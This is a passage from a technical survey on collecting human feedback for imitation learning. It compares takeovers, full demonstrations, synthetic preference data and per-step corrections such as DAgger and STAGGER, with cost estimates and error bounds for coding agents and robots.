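The takeovers took less time to collect and trained better policies. But the system records only what happens after the operator takes control, and the paper doesn't state whether the totals include the time spent watching. If they don't, about 40 seconds of watching per clip would cancel the Copilot's time saving on the cubes, and 10 seconds would cancel it on the peg. The first policy completed the peg task 54% of the time, so an operator would watch roughly one successful run for every failure, and even a run under human control takes 19 seconds. The time saving on the peg may therefore disappear, although the policy would still be better.

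Failed attempts also waste more time in a takeover than in a demonstration. Operators can repeat a failed demonstration at once, but they can't reliably reproduce the robot's failure, so a failed takeover wastes the time they spent watching too. At the default control setting, operators succeeded at the peg task only about 40% of the time. Yan and colleagues reduced this problem with a setting that shrinks the operator's movements.

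The interface can have just as large an effect on how much human time a demonstration takes. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten participants recorded 481 successful demonstrations by guiding a robot arm directly. In the same amount of time, they recorded 151 with a second interface and 28 with a third, which produced no successes on two of the five tasks.

Labeling every step of an agent's run takes a lot of time. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed recorded runs of agents operating a desktop computer. For every step, they marked which subgoal it served, whether that subgoal was feasible and whether the step made progress. Each task took 5 to 20 hours. The 67,264 labels took over 5,000 person-hours, or about four and a half minutes each. Supplying the right action at each step would probably have taken longer.

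Demonstrations of simpler computer tasks take far less time. Two people recorded 312 in a day for *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025), at roughly 3 minutes each. Recording the 22,000 tasks in *OpenCUA* (2025) cost about $20,000, or 91 cents each. The runs in *OSWorld-Pro* were much longer, often hundreds of steps, so the ratio between these figures isn't a fair comparison of the two channels. The figures still show how much a developer saves by correcting only turn 10, if the developer can find it.

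### What a fixed budget buys

A model can supply feedback for far less money than a person. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two as uses of a fixed budget. It priced a human example at $1.30. For a synthetic example, a small model wrote the conversation and two candidate responses, and a larger model judged the pair 32 times and took the majority verdict. This cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization. At these prices, $100 bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones for helpfulness. The paper studied preference comparisons, so its results apply to the four channels only by analogy.

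Researchers trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on budgets from $100 to $1,000, and added a $13,000 budget for human data. They measured the win rate, which is how often a judge model chose the trained model's response over a reference response.

On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Models trained on the best human dataset barely changed up to $1,000, but at $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never matched synthetic data. The Llama model reached a win rate of 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with a peak of 72% with synthetic data. The Qwen model's summarization win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 human examples and recovered only after about 6,000.

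The gains from synthetic data levelled off well before the budget was spent. Every example came from the same 8-billion-parameter generator and the same judge, so further examples probably added less and less new information. More training on them could also make a model worse. At $1,000, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A stronger generator might let performance improve further before levelling off.

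When Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data, nearly every mixture did worse than the better source alone. The weaker source may have diluted the stronger one. Synthetic examples are so cheap that even with 90% of the budget spent on human data, the mixture would contain about 14 synthetic examples for each human one.

The $1.30 is an estimate of labour cost alone, taken from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses from a model. Varying it between $1.00 and $1.60 barely changed the results, but expert work lies far outside that range. Using a model as the judge is a bigger concern, because it might favour the style of model-written data. In a check on 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time on helpfulness, and 78% and 66% of the time on summarization.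 The annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summarization, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. However, both annotators had co-written the paper, and 50 comparisons is a small sample.

### What a price per example leaves out

Crowdworker prices are a poor guide to the cost of skilled work. An expert's assessment in *GDPval* cost $86, so $13,000 would buy about 150 assessments instead of 10,000 crowdworker comparisons. Even $86 is probably too low, because Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it from median wages, while their experts had 14 years of experience on average. Recruitment adds to the cost. Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* needed a degree and at least six months of similar work, and had to pass English and Linux tests before they could label anything.

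Fatigue makes the hundredth judgement harder than the first. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways for people to tell an assistive robot how they would like it to behave. Comparing every pair of options could take 153 questions, and the researchers stopped participants after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Feedback in the participants' own words took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average and felt less demanding. A fair estimate of human time has to include all the comparisons the learner needs, even though each one is quick.

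Attention also lapses, particularly when the agent is slow and usually right. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, described giving an agent a task, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. This saves the time spent watching, but the person can't intervene while the agent works. Some lapses went unnoticed at the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests detecting them by checking the records for review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same, or that doesn't rise when the agent's work gets more complex.

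Hasty feedback saves time overall only if fixing the extra errors takes less time than was saved. To find the break-even point, Lijo divides the minutes saved per correction by the increase in the error rate. Suppose the developer makes corrections without first reading the log. This saves 9 minutes each time, but 15 more corrections in every hundred are wrong. Skipping the log then saves time only if a wrong correction takes less than 60 minutes to find and undo, which is optimistic for an error that has already gone into a training set.

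Disagreement between annotators adds human time because a project needs several people for each label and discards some of their work. For *HelpSteer3*, a dataset of written critiques and edits, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five critiques of each response and kept the three that agreed best. When a response had five critiques, this discarded 40% of them before any other check. They also dropped cases where even those three were far apart, and sent edits back for rework when the editor had followed their own opinion instead of the critiques.

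People disagree even more about where a long run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused an agent's failure. Two students picked the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their answers were more than 20 steps apart. If the developer's team accepted a correction only when two people independently chose the same turn, at 15 minutes each and this rate of agreement, a usable correction would take about 74 minutes instead of 20, which is longer than the 50 minutes for a full demonstration. Some of the rejected corrections would have been good, since a run can often be rescued at more than one turn.

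## Full demonstrations: when they are enough and how they fail

If one person can write the whole fix faster than two people can agree on which turn was faulty, the developer may as well write the fix. The main doubt about demonstrations is whether the agent can recover from its first mistake, because good demonstrations contain no examples of what to do after one.

### The classic worst case

Suppose a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average in a task of T steps.

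But a mistake changes what comes next. Once the coding agent has edited the wrong file at turn 10, it faces a project that no demonstration contains, and its error rate there could be anything. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, so a first mistake at step t costs T − t + 1. The first mistake falls on any given step with probability at most ε, which limits the expected cost to

ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2.

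This grows with the square of T, and researchers usually write it as "order T²ε". For T = 50 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 25, while the sum itself is 12.75. The exact worst case is lower, at 10.9, because a run can have only one first mistake. That is still more than 20 times the 0.5 for errors that don't compound.

The cause is covariate shift. A task comes closer to the worst case when the learner can't get back to situations like those in the demonstrations. If the coding agent searches for the wrong word, it loses only one turn, since the demonstrations probably include a few empty search results. Editing the wrong file can waste the rest of the run.

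### Why longer tasks need not be harder to clone

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that a problem with only three situations can reach the quadratic bound, which became a main argument for methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bound is too pessimistic for behaviour cloning as people now practise it. The older analysis assumes training that minimises the number of wrong actions. Most training minimises the log loss, −ln π(a | s), instead. With that loss, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

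8 · R · ln(2B/δ) / N.

N is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward a single run can earn, B is the number of candidate policies that training chooses from, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. T doesn't appear. For a bug fix scored 0 or 1, R is 1. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 5%, the clone's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 30 turns or 300. The older bound has an extra factor of T, which at 30 turns would make it useless. (A neural network has infinitely many candidate settings, so a measure of its complexity takes the place of ln B.)

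The improvement comes from looking at whole trajectories. The log losses on the steps of a demonstration add up to the negative log of the probability that the policy would have chosen all those actions. Training therefore picks the policy that makes complete demonstrations most probable, which limits the share of runs in which the learner and expert disagree at least once. This share is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because both go through the same situations until they first disagree. The learner loses at most R in a run with a disagreement and nothing in the others.

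Two policies with the same ε can differ greatly by this measure. At T = 50 and ε = 0.01, mistakes that occur independently at each step affect 39.5% of runs. If the same number of mistakes all fall in runs that are wrong at every step, they affect only 1%.

Several assumptions do the work here:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- Total reward must stay bounded as tasks get longer. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, though still not to T².
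- The same network must choose the action at every step, as a language model does. With a separate policy for each step, ln B itself grows with T.
- The expert must be consistent. If the expert's choices vary in ways that affect the reward, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

Foster and colleagues trained new networks to imitate expert networks of the same design. The shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert. Using the same design for both networks ensured that the first assumption held, which nobody can guarantee when a language model imitates a human developer.

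DAgger shows the learner how to recover from mistakes, but Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method beats the bound in general, even where a single mistake is easy to repair. For example, suppose one task in a hundred comes from an unusual kind of project with its own conventions, and the agent gets 100 training runs. There is a 37% chance that none of them involves such a project, whether the expert or the agent is acting. The agent then has to guess the conventions, and a wrong guess can spoil every step of those tasks. This comparison treats a demonstration and a fully labelled run of the agent as the same amount of expert work, and the result changes if the work is counted per labelled situation.

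Interaction works much better than demonstrations alone on some other tasks. Foster and colleagues construct one in which the expert's first action follows a complicated pattern, but the second step can easily repair any error in the first. Behaviour cloning has to learn the pattern, whereas DAgger only has to learn the repair. A developer's searches through a codebase may be similar, because they are hard to predict in detail but a bad search is easy to recover from.

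### When the assumptions fail

An agent can reproduce a command exactly, but a robot can only approximate a joint angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a simple policy, whose actions change smoothly with the situation, can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This is true even in a stable system, where the effects of small disturbances die out by themselves. The learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, so a policy that fits the demonstrations closely may still amplify a small deviation. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth in the error.

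The proof still allows some ways to avoid exponential growth in errors. One is to commit to several actions at a time, which roboticists call action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that fairly short chunks prevent this growth in stable systems, because the policy stops reacting to each of its own small deviations. In unstable systems chunking isn't enough, and the demonstrations have to cover more situations. Evidence of compounding errors in robots is therefore a poor guide to how badly such errors will affect a coding agent.

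Language models have a version of this problem when they can't represent the expert, for instance when a small model imitates a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) compares the trained model with the best one available to the learner. With any objective in the style of next-token prediction, the worst-case ratio between their errors grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Other training methods could avoid this in principle, but may require far more computation.

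Occasional slips by the expert can do even more damage. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a random action with probability η at each turn, and a learner meant to match that expert without the slips. The number of demonstrations needed grows like (1 − η)^(−T), because few long demonstrations are free of slips. Slips in 5% of turns multiply the number by about 5 at 30 turns and by about 170 at 100 turns. If the expert instead labels situations that the learner reaches, the number of runs needed grows only polynomially with T, or not at all if the clean expert is consistent. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, training on the learner's own outputs clearly beat behaviour cloning when the expert was noisy. The two were about equal when the expert was clean, as Foster and colleagues' result would predict.

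### What the recording leaves out

An expert often acts on information that the learner can't see. Sriraman and colleagues mention a human demonstrator who senses more than the robot. In the date example, the developer might open the right file immediately because they wrote the code. Suppose the bug is in the parser in 70% of demonstrations and in the display code in the other 30%, and nothing in the agent's input distinguishes the two. The log loss is lowest if the agent opens the parser 70% of the time. It then picks the right file in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while always opening the parser would be right in 70%. More demonstrations would only make the agent's estimate of the 70% more precise. The developer needs to put the missing information in the agent's input, or demonstrate how somebody without it would find the bug.

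Demonstrations of factual answers can fail in the same way. Suppose an expert writes that a feature arrived in version 4.2 of some library, and the model doesn't know this. Fine-tuning still makes the model more likely to give that answer. The model may memorise that one fact, but it can also learn to make up details, such as version numbers, when it answers other questions. Demonstrations are safer if they show the model looking up facts it doesn't know, or admitting that it doesn't know them.

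A learner can also copy an incidental habit. If the developer always runs a code formatter just before submitting a patch, the rules "submit after the tests pass" and "submit after running the formatter" fit the demonstrations equally well. The wrong rule does no harm while the agent stays on the demonstrated path, because both rules lead to the same action there. But after a wrong edit, the agent may run the formatter and submit a patch that fails its tests. Further demonstrations help only if they distinguish the two rules, for example by including a run where the developer runs the formatter, sees a test fail and does not submit.

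Finally, behaviour cloning trains a model to match the expert, not to surpass them. Foster and colleagues' bound limits how far the learner falls below the expert, even if the expert is poor. A clone can outperform an expert who makes random mistakes, because always choosing the most probable action avoids most of them. But this doesn't remove a bad habit that appears in every demonstration.

### Showing recovery on purpose

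Demonstrators can show how to recover without waiting for the learner to fail. In noise injection, the system adds a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions, and the expert must correct for it. Zhang and colleagues specify that the recording must contain the action the expert intended, since otherwise the learner would copy the disturbance. They also specify that some demonstrations must be free of noise, because the disturbed runs drift from the expert's normal path, and a policy trained only on them will have an error that depends on the size of the noise.

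The method works because the disturbances and the learner's errors pass through the same physical system. The noise therefore pushes the robot furthest in the directions where small errors grow, so the expert ends up demonstrating the most useful corrections. On one simulated robot, a single round of noisy demonstrations did about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

The size of the noise still has to be right. DART, a method from 2017, bases the noise on the differences between the learner's actions and the expert's. Wang and Kantor (2026) say in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that this takes a lot of work, because the expert has to keep acting under noise while someone tunes its strength. Their method lets the expert work undisturbed. It estimates the policy's typical error from the policy's predictions along recorded interventions, shifts the recorded situations by errors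 of that size, and computes a smooth path from each shifted situation back to the recording.

Wang and Kantor tested this on a simulated arm that reaches through a cluttered space. Behaviour cloning on 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of interventions raised this to 87.3%, and adding calibrated noise to the same interventions gave 89.3%. Averaged over all rounds, the noise raised success by 2.8 points. The calibrated noise did about as well as the best fixed noise level, so its advantage is that nobody has to search for that level. The best level also fell as the policy improved. In a more realistic simulation, success after one round was 68.8% with the noise and 57.4% without, but the standard errors were 4 to 6 points. The expert in both simulations was a path-planning program, so the saving in human effort is still an inference.

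A coding agent's commands have no equivalent of a small push, so the nearest substitute is to give the developer a project that already contains a plausible wrong edit and record how they find and undo it. As with the noise, the training loss should exclude the wrong edit.

### Asking for the missing demonstration

A learner can also ask for a demonstration of whatever it understands least. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identifies this from the variation between demonstrations. If people carry a mug across a table at very different distances from a laptop, either the distance doesn't matter to them or they weren't paying attention to it. The recordings fit both explanations, so the robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. It then infers a reward function with a separate rationality coefficient for each feature,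 so that the new demonstrations count heavily for the named feature and lightly for the rest.

Twelve people tried this on a real robot arm. They gave three demonstrations per task after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about, after watching the robot's current behaviour, or with no guidance. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale when the robot named the feature, and worsened by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions.

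Most of this gain depended on the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. With the weighting applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature did change what people did, and those who only watched the robot often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But the main benefit may come from telling the learner what each demonstration is about. The request didn't measurably reduce the participants' workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. In this study, the robot always named the right feature, which it wouldn't always do in practice.

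### Getting more out of a few examples

A handful of demonstrations can be enough for a matter of personal taste, such as how someone writes emails. DITTO, the method presented in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), first fine-tunes the model briefly on the examples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and DITTO assumes that the person would prefer their own version to each of them. It also ranks answers from later stages of training above those from earlier ones. The model trains on these comparisons, writes new answers, and repeats the cycle. A few examples can therefore produce many comparisons without further work from the person.

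In one study, 16 participants each provided four example emails, often by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then compared emails on new topics without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO, running on a model with 7 billion parameters, won 68.8% of its comparisons. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples won 55.5%, GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt won 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participant wrote and refined won 46.9%. These models are old, and a current one might imitate a style much better from examples in its prompt. DITTO's advantage over fine-tuning is more likely to still hold for current models, because both methods started from the same model.

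One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of outputs to see how many preference comparisons would match four demonstrations, and even 500 were not enough. Pairs from the original model hardly helped, because neither output resembled what the person wanted. Comparisons had the same weakness in the four-goal example, where the pair often left out the user's actual goal. The 500-pair result is only suggestive, because it comes from a single annotator and 20 test comparisons.

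The benefit of extra examples soon levelled off. In a separate test on existing emails and blog posts, going from one example to three raised the win rate by 11.9%, while going from three to seven raised it by only about 3 points more. As a side effect of the training, some models refused to write programs, with answers like "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided this by using the personal version only for the tasks it was trained on.

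### Signs that more demonstrations will not help

A low loss on held-out demonstrations is weak evidence that a policy works, because those demonstrations contain only situations the expert reached. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends running the policy on the full task as well. A developer can also train on a quarter, half and all of the demonstrations and compare the success rates. If Foster and colleagues' assumptions roughly hold, each doubling of the data should cut the gap between the policy's success rate and the expert's by about half, or by about 30% if the expert is inconsistent. A gap that falls from 20 points to 10 and then 5 is a good reason to collect more demonstrations. If it falls only from 20 to 19 and stays there, something else is wrong, and a few further checks can narrow down the cause.

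| What the developer observes | Likely cause | What to try instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes the task from an expert's half-completed run, but not from its own | Covariate shift | Corrections or takeovers in the agent's own runs, or demonstrations that start from a mistake |
| The loss stays high even on the training demonstrations, and falls when the input includes the expert's notes | Hidden information | Adding that information to the input, or demonstrating how to find it |
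| The loss stays high whatever the input includes | An inconsistent expert, or a model that can't represent the expert | Agreeing on one way to do the task, or a more capable model |
| The agent's behaviour changes with a detail that shouldn't matter | An incidental feature | Demonstrations in which that detail and the real reason come apart |
| Demonstrations vary widely in something the expert cares about | Lack of attention to that feature | A few demonstrations of that feature alone |
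| The agent already succeeds as often as the expert | The expert's own skill | A better expert, or feedback that judges results |

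## Correcting single steps in situations the learner reaches

If an agent can finish a run that an expert half-completed but not one it half-completed itself, it has no training data about its own mistakes. Per-step corrections supply that data, and DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the classic way to collect them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced it for games and robots.

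### DAgger line by line

1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. In round i, form a mixed policy that takes the expert's action with probability βᵢ at each step and the learner's action otherwise.
3. Run the mixed policy on the task and record every situation it reaches.
4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
5. Add the new pairs of situation and expert action to the dataset.
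6. Train the next policy on the whole dataset by behaviour cloning.
7. After the last round, keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

The first round normally uses β = 1, so the expert does everything and the data are ordinary demonstrations. After that, β has to shrink so that its average over all rounds approaches zero. It can halve every round or drop straight to zero. Mixing in the expert stops a poor early policy from filling the dataset with situations that a better policy would never reach, but the expert has to be present during the run. If a developer only labels logs afterwards, β is zero from the second round on.

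The labels don't change what happened in the run, so in the date example the agent's wrong edit at turn 10 stays in place. The label for turn 11 is what the developer would do after that edit, which is probably to undo it.

Step 6 uses all the data because a policy trained only on the latest round could forget how to handle situations it no longer reaches, and then start reaching them again.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a human expert labelling about 1,000 moments per round. The cloned policy kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because the expert's laps were all alike and rarely showed a recovery. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the clone often got stuck against obstacles because the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. The policy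 trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck. Halving β each round took Mario slightly further than dropping it to zero (3,030 units against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long).

The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A mistake in this task affects later steps only because the learner uses the letter it just predicted to help predict the next one.

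### Recovery cost and the linear bound

The *recovery cost*, μ, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If cost is measured in wasted turns and the developer can undo any wrong edit in two turns, μ is about 2.

Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Now imagine a run in which the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest, and compare it with a run in which the expert takes over one step earlier. The two differ only in who acts at step t. The learner's action there is wrong with probability ε on average, and a wrong action costs at most μ because the expert does everything afterwards. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes, so the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

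μ · T · ε.

With T = 50, ε = 0.01 and μ = 3, this is 1.5, while the quadratic bound for cloning gives 25. If one mistake can ruin all 50 steps, μ is 50 and the advantage disappears.

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε means different things in the two bounds. For cloning, it is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, while for DAgger it is the error rate in situations the learner reaches, including messy ones where the right action may be harder to learn. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT, and its proof assumes a strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) training loss. The simple linear learners in the two games had such a loss, but neural networks don't.

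### When a correction is worth its price

Foster and colleagues found that interaction has no general advantage over cloning when a demonstration and a fully labelled run count as equal work. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measured work per labelled situation instead and reached a different conclusion.

Their method, STAGGER, asks for one label per round. It runs the current policy, picks one situation from the run at random, gets the expert's action there and updates the policy before the next run. At the end, it picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random and uses that policy for the whole task. Leaving out constants and a term for the chance of failure, its reward falls short of the expert's by at most

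μ · T · ln B / N,

where N is the number of labels and B is again the number of candidate policies. (Li and Zhang write H for T.) Because the policy changes after every label, the next question comes from a situation that the improved policy reaches. With a whole run to label at once, the expert might give the same correction twenty times before the learner could use it.

To compare this with cloning, let one label cost as much as C demonstrated steps. The money for N labels then buys CN steps, or CN/T demonstrations, and the bound for cloning becomes R · T · ln B / (CN), where R is again the most reward that a run can earn. STAGGER has the better guarantee if

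C < R/μ.

For example, suppose a task has 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, so that R = 100, and the recovery cost is 5. The break-even price of a label is then 20 demonstrated steps. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 labels reduce the shortfall to at most about 7 points. If each label costs as much as 10 demonstrated steps, the same budget buys 100 demonstrations, and cloning falls short by at most about 14 points. If each label costs as much as 20 steps, cloning's bound is also about 7 points, and at 40 steps it is about 3.5.

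In the invented times for the date bug, a demonstration took 50 minutes for 30 turns and a correction took 20 minutes, so C is 12. A fix earns 1 or nothing, so R is 1. Corrections therefore have the better guarantee if a single wrong command, with the developer taking over immediately afterwards, lowers the chance of a fix by less than about 8 percentage points. That seems likely for edits under version control. (Both formulas are upper limits with constants left out, so a price near the break-even point settles nothing.)

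Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated robots that walk or run for up to 1,000 steps, with a trained network as the expert. Their main label budgets were 400 for the two easier robots and 1,200 for the two harder ones, and they later extended these to 2,000 and 4,000. When one label counted the same as one demonstrated step, STAGGER did better than cloning and varied less between repeats, though its lead was smaller on the easier robots. It matched or beat cloning on several robots even with half as many labels.

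Some of this advantage may come from STAGGER's more varied examples. The clone received its examples in order along each demonstration, so 400 of them covered less than half of one run, while STAGGER's 400 came from 400 different runs. Training the clone on steps drawn from many demonstrations would make the comparison fairer.

Corrections worked better when the labels were spread across many runs. When the expert labelled every step of each run, the method did worse than STAGGER and often worse than cloning, because the early runs went badly and the expert still had to label them to the end. The gap was smaller for the two robots whose runs end when they fall over. A developer should probably also stop labelling a run once the agent has no hope of recovering.

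The analysis doesn't count the computing time for the learner's runs. STAGGER needs a new run for every label, so 1,200 labels from a coding agent with half-hour runs could take up to 600 hours of computing, plus an update to the model after each label. Li and Zhang suggest labelling a batch of situations from each run as a compromise, which did about as well in earlier work.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

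If a mistake can't be undone, μ can be as large as R. Corrections are then worthwhile only if each takes no more effort than a single demonstrated step, which is almost never the case. Li and Zhang illustrate this with an agent moving along a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. Early policies fall almost immediately, so the expert labels very little of the edge, and the learner still performs far worse than the expert even after many labels. Starting from demonstrations avoids this. The guarantee can be too pessimistic, though, because it uses the worst action in any situation, even if the learner would hardly ever take it.

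Collecting the labels is also dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out that the expert in DAgger labels actions without full control of the robot, which is a safety risk on real machines. A coding agent, by contrast, can make its mistakes in a disposable copy of the project.

Labels that take a long time to collect have the same effect as mistakes that are hard to recover from. If two people must agree on which turn to correct, so that a usable correction takes 74 minutes, C rises from 12 to 44. Corrections then have the better guarantee only if a wrong command lowers the chance of a fix by less than about 2 percentage points.

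Li and Zhang also assume that the expert is consistent and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. When the learner can't, corrections may do better or worse than demonstrations. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) found both outcomes in simulation. On 100 random grid worlds, a linear learner too simple to copy the expert did better with DAgger than with demonstrations, and a more flexible learner did equally well with both.

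On another task, a linear policy had to steer an object that was four times heavier in one region. The expert's route avoided that region, but DAgger's early policies entered it, so the learner had to fit one rule to both weights. It never matched the expert, although training on demonstrations alone was enough to do so. Corrections therefore help a limited learner when they cover situations it will keep reaching, but hurt it when they cover situations a better policy would avoid.

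A poor early policy can even trap the learner permanently. Laskey and colleagues describe a racing car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. If an early policy takes the track, the learner receives one label for taking the road and many more for driving through mud. A learner that minimises its average error can match nearly all of these labels and still take the wrong turn. In the version they analyse mathematically, the learner can only choose between always going left and always going right. At their settings, it has a 25% chance of getting stuck after one initial demonstration, but only 0.4% after four.

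### Experts who know too much

Hidden information may also prevent a learner from copying the expert. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) studied this with a simulated clinic. About 100 patients call one after another, and the policy must assign each to one of four doctors or turn them away. Urgent patients tend to call late, so a good policy keeps some appointments free.

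The experts were optimisation programs. One had access to every future call, one planned for a single possible future, and the others planned for 5, 15 or 30 possible futures at once. Each was used to train a policy on 4,000 simulated sessions, either all at once or in 400 rounds of DAgger.

| Expert | Average cost with cloning | Average cost with DAgger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all future calls | 2,137 | 1,957 | 8.5% |
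| Plans for one future | 1,962 | 1,943 | 0.9% |
| Plans for 5 futures | 1,758 | 1,748 | 0.5% |
| Plans for 15 futures | 1,695 | 1,694 | 0.1% |
| Plans for 30 futures | 1,679 | 1,674 | 0.2% |

Interaction helped mainly with the expert that knew the future. According to Gawas and colleagues, this expert's demonstrations covered a narrow range of situations because it never had to deal with a surprise, and DAgger made it replan from the learner's worse positions. The other experts' demonstrations already resembled what the learner would face. The small gains from interacting with those experts may overstate the benefit of interaction, since DAgger could pick the best of 400 policies on a validation set while cloning produced only one.

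Interaction did not make up for the missing information. The expert that knew the future had an average cost of only 1,299 when it made the decisions itself, yet even with DAgger it trained a worse policy than the 5-future expert did without interaction. DAgger also raised the training time with this expert from half an hour to 13.5 hours. So if the developer wrote the buggy code, more corrections from them may help less than labels from a colleague who didn't write it. These results come from one scheduling problem in which all the experts were programs, so other tasks may turn out differently.

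### Labelling without control

Labeling a recording is also harder for a human expert than steering the robot. The expert has to predict the effect of a movement that will never happen, rather than seeing at once what each movement does and adjusting the next one.

Laskey and colleagues compared demonstrations with corrective labels by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. In one condition, each student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. In the other, each student gave 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 of the robot's own runs, using a mouse to show on a half-speed video how the arm should have moved. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained partly on labels.

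Five of the students then tried to use the labelling interface to reproduce their own demonstrations, which covered situations they had chosen. The correlation between their original controller inputs and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

Laskey and colleagues also blame the harder situations that the robot got into, because policies trained with labels predicted held-out labels less accurately. But the held-out labels came from the same awkward interface, so inaccurate labelling could also explain that result. Purely random errors would matter less, since both methods still reached the expert's level in the grid worlds with enough data, even when 30% of the labels were randomly replaced. But people's labelling errors probably follow a pattern, such as always suggesting movements that are too large, and more data would not correct that.

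Later robot research has largely avoided the problem. *RoboCopilot* (2025), a system for teaching two-armed robots, lets the operator take control instead of labelling afterwards, which the paper describes as especially hard for robot manipulation.

The difficulty should be smaller for a coding agent, because a command is easier to specify than a movement and the developer can try it out before submitting it as a label. They can restore the project to its state at turn 10, run the command and check whether the output is what they expected. This takes extra time, but it gives the developer some of the feedback that Laskey's students lacked.

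### Asking only when the learner is unsure

Many variants of DAgger call the expert only when a signal suggests trouble, because most situations in a run need no correction. The first three methods in this table hand control to the expert at that point. The last lets the teacher review the learner's plan before the learner acts.

| Method | What brings in the expert | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
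| SafeDAgger | A second network predicts that the learner's action would differ too much from the expert's | The second network also needs training and can be wrong |
| EnsembleDAgger | Several copies of the policy disagree, or their average action is too far from the expert's | Checking the distance requires the expert's action at every step |
| ThriftyDAgger | The situation looks new or risky, with a fixed target for how often to ask | The target ignores how well the learner is doing |
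| ASkDAgger | The learner's uncertainty exceeds a threshold that adapts to the teacher's answers | It suits occasional high-level decisions, not continuous control |

The threshold is hard to set by hand. Kobayashi (2026) notes in *CubeDAgger* that nobody knows in advance how much the copies in an ensemble will disagree, and adds a training term that keeps their disagreement near a chosen level. LazyDAgger, a successor to SafeDAgger, uses two thresholds. The expert takes over above the higher one and gives control back only below the lower one, which prevents rapid switching.

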